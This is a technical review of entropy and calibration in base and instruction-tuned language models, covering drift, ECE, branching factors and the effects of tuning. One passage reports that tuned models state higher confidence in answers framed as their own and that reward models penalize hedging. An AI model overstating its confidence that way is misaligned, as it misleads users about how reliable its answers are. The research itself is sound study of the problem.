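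The fitting runs backwards from the last token. Nothing follows the last token, so the procedure only has to choose $\lambda_T$ to minimise the log loss there. With the last step fixed, it samples continuations from many human openings, measures their entropy and trains a predictor of future entropy. That predictor makes it possible to fit the step before, and so on back to the first token. If every predictor has an average error of at most $\delta$, and every $\lambda_t$ is close enough to its optimum that the slope of the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the total calibration error is at most

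$$2T\delta+\sum_t(1+\lambda_t)\varepsilon,$$

and the log loss is no higher than before.

The procedure needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. Each predictor needs its own data from repeated sampling. Nobody yet knows how accurately a neural network can predict future entropy. The theorem therefore shows only that calibration is possible without raising log loss. This matters because every practical method does raise it.

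### Larger base models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues tested four families of models: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from the WritingPrompts forum and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. Each setting had 5,000 examples, and in each example the model started from 128 tokens of human text and generated up to 1,024 tokens.

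In every family, the base models' entropy rose as they generated text, while their log loss on human text did not. On the two text datasets, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose less in the larger models. Other researchers have found that entropy falls during generation in different settings.

The measured entropies could be slightly too high because the models generated text at full precision, but versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter computed the surprisals. Each measurement is therefore the entropy of the full model plus its KL divergence from the compressed one. The effect is probably small, and it would not by itself explain a gap that widens along the text.

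Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model of rare tokens. In it, a language model is trained on $m$ tokens drawn independently from a power law, where the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. The language model can handle tokens that appeared at least twice in training. If it generates a token that appeared only once, it produces high-entropy text from then on.

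Let $d$ be the chance of derailing at each step and $C$ the extra entropy afterwards. While $dt$ is small, the average entropy at step $t$ is about

$$H_0+d\,t\,C.$$

If $d=0.0001$ and $C=3$ nats, the excess reaches about 0.3 nats after 1,000 steps. This average across texts rises smoothly, even though each text is either fine or completely derailed.

The chance of derailing is the total probability of all the tokens seen exactly once. A token seen about once has a probability of roughly $1/m$, which puts its rank near $m^{1/\alpha}$. There are therefore about $m^{1/\alpha}$ such tokens, each with a probability of about $1/m$, and their total is

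$$d\propto m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and 1,000 times more data reduces derailing by a factor of 10. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because a larger sample keeps adding new rare tokens. Modern models have seen most single tokens many times, so Cao and colleagues suppose the same argument applies to rare concepts and facts.

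They measured $\alpha$ from word frequencies in each dataset and compared the predicted exponents with ones fitted to the calibration errors. The older families are Pythia and Llama 2, and the newer ones are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted, older families | Fitted, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
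| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all families, the exponent was around −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. A model 100 times larger would therefore have a calibration error about 21 per cent lower on text and 75 per cent lower on code.

The measured drift is much better established than this explanation for it. Three datasets are too few to confirm a relationship between the two exponents, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires $\alpha$ to be greater than 1, so the prediction for Wikipedia falls outside its range. The theory concerns the amount of training data, while the fits use the number of parameters, and the two match only if developers increase both in proportion.

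Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers add a late stage of pre-training on cleaner, less varied text. If so, some narrowing happens before post-training starts, and comparing a tuned model with its base model won't reveal it.

### Instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss

Users of tuned models rarely see text become incoherent after a few hundred words. To find out why, Cao and colleagues compared base models at temperature 1 with the same models at temperatures down to 0.8, and with the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Pythia has no tuned version, so this part of the study covers three model families.

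Lowering the temperature reduced entropy and raised log loss. Instruction tuning did the same in Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, and the largest tuned models ended with entropy below their log loss. The temperature that removed the calibration error was similar for models of all sizes. The effect of tuning varied more. In Qwen2.5, tuning reduced entropy and raised log loss more in larger models, but not every family showed this trend. Tuning appeared to increase the calibration error in Llama 3, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer settings, so this result is weak evidence against the general pattern.

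Pre-training minimises log loss on human text, so nearly any later change will increase it. A more informative comparison is how much tuning and a lower temperature each raise log loss for the same fall in entropy. If tuning raises log loss more, it has done something other than make the model favour its most likely next tokens.

"Entropy too low" here means lower than the model's own log loss on human text. That log loss is never below the entropy of human text, so a model whose entropy exceeds it must have more entropy than human text. A model whose entropy is below its log loss may still have as much entropy as human text, or more.

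For example, suppose tuning lowers a model's entropy from 3.0 to 2.7 nats per token and raises its log loss on human text from 2.5 to 2.9. The calibration error (entropy minus log loss) goes from +0.5 to −0.2. More than half of that change comes from the log loss, and the tuned model's entropy is still above the base model's log loss of 2.5, which is an upper estimate of the entropy of human text. Anyone using this measure should report entropy and log loss separately, and compare the tuned model's entropy with both models' log losses.

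A real fall in entropy can also have a good cause, since a tuned model that becomes incoherent less often will have lower entropy. But entropy can also fall because the model writes more predictable prose even when it stays coherent. An average over all generations cannot distinguish these causes, but the spread of entropies across individual texts could. If tuning mainly prevents incoherence, the incoherent texts should disappear and the ordinary ones should keep their entropy.

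The experiment would probably miss a shift between kinds of text, as in the two-mode example of the previous section, because 128 tokens of human prose already determine the mode. Testing for such a shift requires the model to write the whole text itself.

Preference tuning could plausibly push entropy below the calibrated level. If raters favour probable text, the optimum in the previous section raises the probability of whole texts to a power greater than one, as the global repair does when entropy is too high. The repair uses the power that gives the lowest log loss on human text. In preference tuning, the power depends instead on the strength of the raters' bias and the penalty for divergence, so it can be too large. However, the released models went through several stages of training, and the experiment does not show which stage lowered the entropy.

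### Whether log loss measures lost diversity

Cao and colleagues treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity. A model can keep this loss low only by giving reasonable probability to whatever people write, so a rise in the loss suggests that the model now covers less of human writing. This interpretation is fair for base models at different temperatures.

The comparison is more doubtful for tuned models. Developers train them to answer as an assistant, usually inside special markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. A passage cut from the middle of a Wikipedia article fits neither the role nor the format. The model might give the passage a low probability but write something very similar if a user asked for an encyclopaedia article. Its log loss would then rise even though it could still write such text as well as before.

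The effect on average log loss depends on whether the extra loss occurs once or at every token. Suppose a tuned model has a 1 per cent chance of continuing the document and a 99 per cent chance of replying as an assistant. The human continuation then adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats of loss, but only at the point where the model chooses between the two. Averaged over 1,024 tokens, that is 0.0045 nats per token. A single change of role therefore cannot explain a large rise in average log loss, but a preference for the assistant's style of wording throughout the text could.

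The same arithmetic shows that log loss can fail to reveal a drop in diversity. In the two-mode example, tuning removed 89 per cent of the entropy by making ordinary prose 99 times less likely. This adds about 4.6 nats to the total log loss of a human text in ordinary prose, which is negligible per token if the text is long.

Researchers could partly separate these effects by plotting the extra log loss at each position. Extra loss that appears at the start and then vanishes suggests an effect of the choice of role or kind of text. They could also put the human text in the tuned model's answer slot, after a request for that kind of writing. Any rise in log loss that then disappears came from the format. A rise that remains could reflect a change of style as well as lost coverage, so researchers would also need to measure diversity directly.

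### Too much entropy and too little variety

The finding that base models have too much entropy seems to conflict with *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, which found that models' continuations were less varied than the real ones. Its main experiment gave OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo three tokens from a training document and compared the next two tokens each model generated with the two that followed in the document.

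The study measures entropy from how similar the texts are in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarities between all pairs of texts form a matrix, whose entropy is high when the embeddings spread out in many directions. The entropy of the openings paired with their continuations, minus the entropy of the openings alone, measures the variety that the continuations add. The exponential of this difference is an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

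In a sample of 20,000 pairs, this number was 339 for OLMo's training data. OLMo reached 297 when sampling from its full distribution, 287 with top-p truncation at 0.9, and 219 when always choosing the most likely token. With full sampling, Pythia reached 242, compared with 263 for its training data, and GPT-Neo reached 239, compared with 260. A newer model, OLMo-3-7B, fell short by 12 per cent. These numbers rise with sample size, so they can be compared only between samples of equal size.

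A simple word count is consistent with this result. The country names in OLMo's training continuations were as varied as a set of 54 equally common names, compared with 42 for those in its fully sampled output.

The choice of models cannot explain the disagreement with Cao and colleagues, because both studies tested Pythia at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. One difference is that Cao and colleagues found a gap that widens over 1,024 tokens, whereas the longest continuations in the other study had 64, so errors had fewer tokens over which to accumulate.

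The two kinds of entropy also respond to different changes in the text. If a model inserts a random misspelling into every sentence, its surprisal rises at each misspelling, but the meanings of its sentences hardly change. If it also replaces hundreds of rare place names with a few common ones, its range of meanings shrinks, even if the misspellings keep its total surprisal high. A base model could make both errors, generating tokens that people would not write and too rarely producing the unusual content found in human text.

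The design of the diversity study may exaggerate the shortfall. A real continuation depends on the whole document before it, but the model was given only a few tokens and may have treated them as the start of a new text. Consistent with this, the average gap for OLMo's 64-token continuations fell from 50 to 28 as the opening grew from 8 to 32 tokens. The study's explanation is that longer openings leave fewer plausible continuations, and both could be true.

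Adjusting the temperature cannot correct both excess entropy and too little variety. Cao and colleagues had to lower it to bring base models' entropy down to their log loss. In the diversity study, OLMo's short continuations matched the variety of its training data only when the temperature was raised to about 1.9, and at that temperature 7 per cent of the output lay outside the estimated range of real continuations.

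## Why per-token calibration does not settle the question

Most research on calibration concerns single predictions rather than long texts. A model is calibrated per token if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence are correct. This is much easier to measure than the entropy of long texts. But a model that is calibrated per token can still write text with the wrong statistics, and per-token calibration can fail while the model's longer writing stays the same.

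### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

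Here is an example with 100 predictions in three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The ECE is $0.5\times0.15+0.3\times0.05+0.2\times0=0.09$.

Overall, 72 of these predictions are correct. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.72 would have an ECE of zero. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) points out that such confidences do not help distinguish likely errors from likely truths.

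Researchers can use this measure to check the probability a model gives each next token in human text. *Full-ECE* (2024) argues for including the whole vocabulary, not only the most likely token, because sampling can select any token. In multiple-choice tests, researchers check the probabilities of the answer letters. They can also apply the measure to the confidence a model states in words when asked, which may not match its underlying probabilities.

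Ordinary text has no obvious standard for a correct prediction. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) treated the most common human guess as the right answer. By that standard, a language model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.141, while two distributions built from people's guesses had worse ECEs of 0.500 and 0.396. If 40 per cent of people choose the most popular word, its true probability is 0.4, but this scoring counts it as correct every time.

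### Answers before and after tuning

The best-known evidence that preference tuning harms calibration comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated when the questions listed lettered options. A version tuned with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also showed that the base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and that post-training made this match significantly worse.

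Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. It tests each tuned model with a plain prompt and with the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. It computes ECE over all four options for each question.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
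|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning made every model more accurate and less calibrated. It added 0.131 to the ECE on average, and the chat format added another 0.027.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a base model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 per cent, moving probability away from its top answers would reduce its log loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Training on log loss should find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

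Preference tuning has a different objective, so it need not preserve calibration. If the reward model scores the base model's most likely answer $\beta$ higher than the alternatives, confidence in that answer rises from 60 to 80 per cent at the optimum, with no gain in accuracy.

To test this on free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO. Base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, as the theory allows, because a model may be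 unable to predict its answer before it finishes reasoning.

Post-training does not always worsen calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured calibration on trivia questions. A model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its base model. Two models trained with only supervised fine-tuning had ECEs 0.073 and 0.015 higher than their counterparts without reasoning training, and one trained with only reinforcement learning had an ECE 0.042 higher. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that tuning worsened calibration on multiple-choice questions but improved some measures on questions without fixed options.

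### Confidence in words, and repairs

The evidence on stated confidence is also mixed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 wrote out were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the tuned models in chat format had an average ECE of 0.61, against 0.39 for the base models. Part of the disagreement may come from their test, which asked about all four options in turn and so penalizes a model that gives high confidence to any answer it is shown.

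They also found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own. Moving the same answer into the user's turn lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked, and improved calibration. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a drop of 8 to 22 points.

Rewards may also discourage hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, answers with confident phrases 0.8, and answers with phrases expressing doubt −1.9. Language models still used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones when the temperature was raised.

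Other repairs act on the probabilities. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token and reports improvements of 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model again with an objective that includes calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) applies a newer training method to four open models that were poorly calibrated after RLHF or DPO.

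Some models report a confidence of exactly 1, which temperature scaling cannot correct because 1 raised to any power is still 1. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini did this on 45.7 per cent of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7 per cent. A correction that mapped these scores to observed accuracy reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MMLU to 0.048.

The success of a single temperature on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that it would work on long texts. If tuning raises the probabilities of the answer letters to the power 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 reverses this exactly, because the whole answer is one token. Over many tokens, sharpening whole texts differs from sharpening each token, as the example with A and B showed. A temperature that corrects the probabilities of the answer letters could therefore leave longer texts distorted. *Calibrated Language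 Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) similarly distinguishes the GPT-4 result, which concerns a multiple-choice test, from the calibration of generated text.

### Calibrated predictions, wrong text

A predictor can be calibrated on the sticky source, which repeats its last symbol 90 per cent of the time, without matching the source's entropy rate. A predictor that always gives A and B equal probability is 50 per cent confident and right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Its entropy and log loss are both 1 bit per symbol, so it is also entropy calibrated. But it generates independent, equally likely symbols, with an entropy rate of 1 bit per symbol, compared with 0.469 for the source.

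Sorting the predictions by the previous symbol reveals the error. After an A, another A follows 90 per cent of the time, but the predictor still assigns it a probability of 50 per cent. ECE groups predictions only by their stated probability, so the error averages out. Log loss does reveal it if there is a better predictor to compare with.

A calibration test for whole texts can have the same gap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes every text to which a model gives more than a certain probability, then compares the set's total probability under the model and under the training distribution. The paper notes that a uniform distribution over all plausible texts passes this test without encoding any knowledge of the language. No text exceeds the threshold, so both totals are zero.

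Good calibration on human text also does not guarantee stable generation. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words at each step. On human text, its probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.001, so its ECE is at most about 0.001. Human text never contains the switch, so a test on human text never includes the contexts in which the model fails.

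Post-training could also change long texts with little effect on per-token calibration. In the two-mode example, tuning removed most of the entropy, but if the first token determines the mode, only one prediction in a 1,000-token human text changes, which can move the ECE by at most 0.002. Conversely, a model could become overconfident in its choice of answer letter and write everything else as before.

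### Misjudging rare sequences

Testing a model's probabilities for whole sequences requires knowing the true probabilities, which nobody knows for English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by creating an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and sampled from it at a temperature of 0.85, so they could compute the exact probability of any sequence. They then trained new models on 1 million sampled sequences and tested them on 500,000 others.

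The error for a sequence $x$ is

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(x)-\log p_{\text{source}}(x),$$

which is negative when the model underestimates it. The new models underestimated most test sequences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. By about the fifth pass through the data, a GPT-2 model gave the training sequences almost exactly the right probabilities, yet it still underestimated the test sequences. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the error at first, after which it levelled off.

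Some of this follows from the definitions. Averaged over sequences from the source, the error equals minus the KL divergence of the model from the source, so any imperfect model must underestimate on average. Rare sequences also tend to be long, so a steady error per token adds up to a larger total. LeBrun and colleagues learned more by testing where the missing probability went. They applied up to 30 random edits (swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens) to each test sequence, which produced 15 million altered sequences. The model gave too little probability to rare but genuine sequences and too much to heavily edited ones, but it did not overestimate common genuine sequences.

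This study tested base models, so the distortion it shows exists before post-training. The models were small and the sequences had at most 128 tokens, so the size of the error may be very different in current models. The pattern fits what Cao and colleagues later found, that base models drift towards excess entropy, which they attribute to rare material. Kalai and colleagues connect rarity to factual errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

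Errors also grew when LeBrun and colleagues lowered the temperature of the source, which made its language more predictable. Their models spread probability too widely, whereas people usually worry that post-training concentrates it too much. A tuned model could have both faults, putting too much probability on malformed texts and too little on most well-formed ones.

### What tuned models predict and what they repeat

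*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned by RLHF or similar methods, both on human text and on the models' own output. The tuned models predicted the next token worse on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and chat data, and remained worse after both versions received further training on each collection. The unfamiliar format of the text could explain some of the original gap, but further training should have reduced that effect. Longer training might still have closed the gap.

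Overconfidence alone cannot explain the loss. Li and colleagues had the Llama 2 models predict the final word of story passages and counted the wrong candidates that each model ranked above the right one. Changing the temperature does not affect this count, because it depends only on the order of the candidates. After tuning, the count rose from 7.6 to 10.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Tuning had therefore changed how the models ranked words, as well as how strongly they favoured them.

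On their own text, tuned models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while base models averaged well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. On human text, the tuned models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so someone who looked only at human text would miss most of the concentration.

Li and colleagues then drew 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They sampled the base models at top-p 0.7 and the tuned models at 0.9 so that both used a similar share of distinct short phrases. Still, the most common 10-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60 per cent of the tuned models' replies on average, almost twice the share for base models. About a quarter of the tuned replies shared a 25-token sequence, about the length of a sentence. The shared passages often came in the same order, with varied text between them, and the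 overlap was greatest near the beginning and end of the replies.

Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and argue that they help a model plan. A model that can predict its own later text can write a long, coherent reply, but it becomes worse at predicting other people's text. The researchers suspect this trade-off is unavoidable for a model of fixed size. Their experiments show that the two changes occur together, but not that one requires the other. The prompts were also questions for an assistant, so the base models' output may have varied partly because they did not consistently answer as one.

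Neither calibration on human text nor the entropy of a single reply can show that 60 out of 100 replies share a passage. The measures below condition on different text and cover different spans, so they can miss different faults.

| Measure | What it conditions on | Horizon | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token ECE | Human text so far | One token | Ignored context; drift during generation; rare changes with large effects |
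| ECE of multiple-choice answers | A question and its options | One answer | Any change in longer writing |
| ECE of confidence in words | A question and a proposed answer | One answer | Changes in the underlying probabilities |
| ECE of sampled answers grouped by meaning | A question | One complete answer | Repeated wording; lost variety where no answer is correct |
| Log loss on human text | Human text so far | Whole text, one token at a time | Drift during generation; a shift between kinds of text |
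| Entropy calibration error | The model's own text, compared with human text | Whole text | Errors that cancel; a poor model whose entropy equals its log loss |
| Error in sequence probability | A source with known probabilities | Whole sequence | Faults that appear only with real language |
| Passages shared between replies | The same prompt | Many replies | The same ideas in different words; sameness across prompts |

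## The effective number of continuations and the effect of output length

Li and colleagues tested tuned models on the models' own text and found that the top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. The branching factor expresses this kind of concentration as an effective number of choices. A model with a branching factor of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it chose each token from 8 equally likely ones. Computing it requires only the model's own output, which avoids the problem of scoring human text in an unfamiliar format. But the branching factor depends heavily on the sampling settings and doesn't account for the length of the output.

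### Definition and estimation

If a model's outputs have $T$ tokens and a total entropy of $H$ nats, the branching factor is

$$B=e^{H/T}.$$

A tree that splits into $B$ branches at each of $T$ steps has $B^T=e^H$ endpoints. A uniform distribution over that many texts would have the same entropy as the model's distribution. An entropy of 3 bits per token gives a branching factor of $2^3=8$.

Computing $H$ exactly would mean summing over every possible text, so Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate it from samples. At each position in a sampled text, they can compute the entropy $h_t$ of the whole next-token distribution. By the chain rule, the sum of these entropies, averaged over samples, equals $H$. Using the surprisal $s_t$ of the sampled token instead takes less computation, because it requires only one probability per position.

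For long texts the two options give nearly the same answer:

$$P\!\left(\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{C}{T\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that entropy is expected surprisal, so the gap $s_t-h_t$ at each position has an expected value of zero whatever the preceding text. Gaps at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If no variance exceeds $C$, the average gap has a variance of at most $C/T$, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the bound. For example, if the gap at each token has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the average over 900 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. An average gap of that size changes the branching factor by about 5 per cent.

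The theorem assumes that the text came from the same distribution that supplies the probabilities, and that log-probabilities are bounded, which the limited numerical precision of real models ensures. Unlike the classical result for long sequences, it does not assume that the source is stationary or ergodic (meaning that one long text is representative of all the others). Without these assumptions, it describes only the sampled text. Suppose a model writes template-like text at 0.3 bits per token in half of its replies and ordinary prose at 3 bits per token in the other half. Its average is 1.65 bits, but the estimate from any one long reply will be close to 0.3 or 3, so estimating the average requires a sample of many replies.

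Yang and colleagues use the exact entropies for short outputs and surprisals for longer ones, and recommend switching somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. They report that their estimates rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. They conclude that small samples miss rare, high-entropy outputs and that their branching factors are lower bounds. The rise could come from a skewed distribution, but not from bias in the usual sense, because the average of independent samples has the same expected value at any sample size. With a skewed distribution, most small samples would miss the rare outputs and give slightly low estimates, while a few would include one and give estimates that are much too high.

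### Base and tuned models on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five tasks: MMLU exam questions, writing that had to avoid a list of banned words, news articles, stories, and continuations of random strings. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90 per cent. The tuned models received their prompts in chat format.

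Overall, the base models' branching factors were roughly 2 to 5 times those of the tuned models. At the start of an output the difference could be much larger, with a branching factor of about 12 for base models and 1.2 for tuned models, or 3.6 and 0.3 bits per token. The paper's abstract reports this tenfold gap only for the opening positions, though an appendix still gives the two figures as averages. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. Adding information to the prompt did not always lower the branching factor, and a longer list of banned words could raise it.

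The gap nearly vanished in a test on MMLU's science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6. Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its tuned version 1.28, while the 8-billion-parameter pair had 1.35 and 1.31. A lower temperature removes much of a base model's uncertainty, and questions with one right answer give both models fewer options. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Over 300 tokens, however, even the difference between 1.31 and 1.28 adds up to 10 bits, or about 1,000 times as many effective texts for the base model.

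A low branching factor could explain why sampling settings matter less for tuned models, since truncation has few plausible tokens to remove. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and turned off truncation, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter base model fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while the tuned model's fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. But the accuracy of the tuned 8-billion-parameter model fell from 63.0 to 50.5, so post-training did not make every model insensitive to these settings.

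Some models come with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which show where the branching factor falls. On stories, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and DPO lowered it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered it more than supervised fine-tuning did, by 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent. In a separate set of open checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm each then lowered it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, can therefore account for most of the narrowing.

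These comparisons are safest within a model family because the branching factor depends on how a tokenizer splits up the text. Yang and colleagues therefore compare ratios of the base model's branching factor to the tuned model's, for models that share a tokenizer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on this work, describes the branching factor as "token-invariant", but dividing by the number of tokens does not remove its dependence on the tokenizer.

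The branching factor also can't replace a measure of diversity across samples. The model that recites one of 16 fixed stories has a branching factor of about 1.003, but a model that always told the same story with a few trivial variations in wording would have the same branching factor. When Yang and colleagues compared the branching factor with the share of distinct phrases in the outputs, the correlation was positive for some models and tasks, negative for others and absent for the rest.

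### Why the branching factor falls along an output

In most of these tests, the branching factor fell as the output grew, in base and tuned models alike. It fell even when the prompt was a random string, so the decline doesn't require a meaningful topic. Yang and colleagues also replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model, but it stayed lower in tuned models and came back down sooner.

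They conclude that the fall comes from a model conditioning on its own text, and that post-training sets the level and makes the early fall steeper. The experiment supports the claim about post-training better than the first claim. Any coherent context might make the next token easier to predict, whoever wrote it, and surprisal on human documents also drops sharply at the beginning. Replacing the model's text with an equally long human passage, as well as with random tokens, would help separate the two explanations.

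Surprising information can also raise the branching factor partway through a task. In one test, a model received a plan, such as moving a package through a warehouse, and then a message about its progress. News that a cart blocked the route raised the branching factor more than news that all was well. The effect was smaller in heavily tuned models, and sometimes close to zero.

#### Steering a base model with a few words

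If the base model can already produce low-entropy text, a short opening in a tuned model's style might be enough to elicit it. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of each answer, with Llama 3 8B Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general requests and more slowly on MMLU.

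This is what one would expect from the two-mode example, where a few opening tokens determine how predictable the rest of the text is. Because the tuned model is smaller, superior ability is also unlikely to explain the drop. However, the tuned model supplies words exactly where the base model is uncertain, and any confident choice there might have lowered the entropy of what came next, whatever its style. As a control, a small base model could supply those words instead. If the branching factor then fell just as far, the tuned style would not be the cause.

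#### Resampling from the middle of an answer

Yang and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They cut answers to MMLU questions after 25 or 200 tokens and had the model write new endings. Accuracy dropped in both cases, and more sharply after 200 tokens. They interpret this as a sign that the model had committed to a line of reasoning and that leaving it caused errors.

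The chain rule makes this interpretation doubtful. Drawing an opening from a model and then drawing an ending from the same model is just ordinary sampling in two steps:

$$P(\text{opening})\,P(\text{ending}\mid\text{opening})=P(\text{whole answer}).$$

Sampling new endings should not change average accuracy if the settings stay the same and the openings are not a selected group. The drop must have come from another difference, such as openings taken from unusually good answers, different sampling settings or a length limit. A majority vote over several endings could also be less accurate if they all shared one opening, because their errors would be correlated. That would be a real form of commitment, but it would not mean that the new endings were individually worse.

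### When total entropy and entropy per token disagree

Suppose a base model writes stories of 100 tokens with 3 bits of entropy per token, and its tuned version writes stories of 400 tokens with 1 bit per token. The branching factor falls from 8 to 2, but the total entropy rises from 300 to 400 bits because the stories are longer. The effective number of stories therefore grows by a factor of $2^{100}$.

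Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that comparisons of base and tuned models have neglected this effect. Their measure, Canopy Entropy, is the total entropy of the length $N$ and the text $Y$ for a given prompt:

$$H(N,Y)=H(N)+H(Y\mid N).$$

A finished text determines its own length, so this is the entropy of complete outputs. To estimate it, they add up the next-token entropies along each sample until the model stops, counting the option to stop as one of the possible tokens, and average the sums.

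There are also two ways to average entropy per token. The branching factor gives each output equal weight, while dividing total entropy by average length gives each token equal weight. In an example from the paper, half of a model's essays have 2 words, each chosen from 100 options, and half have 10 words, each chosen from 2. The branching factor is about 14, but the token-weighted figure is about 4 because most of the words come from the long essays.

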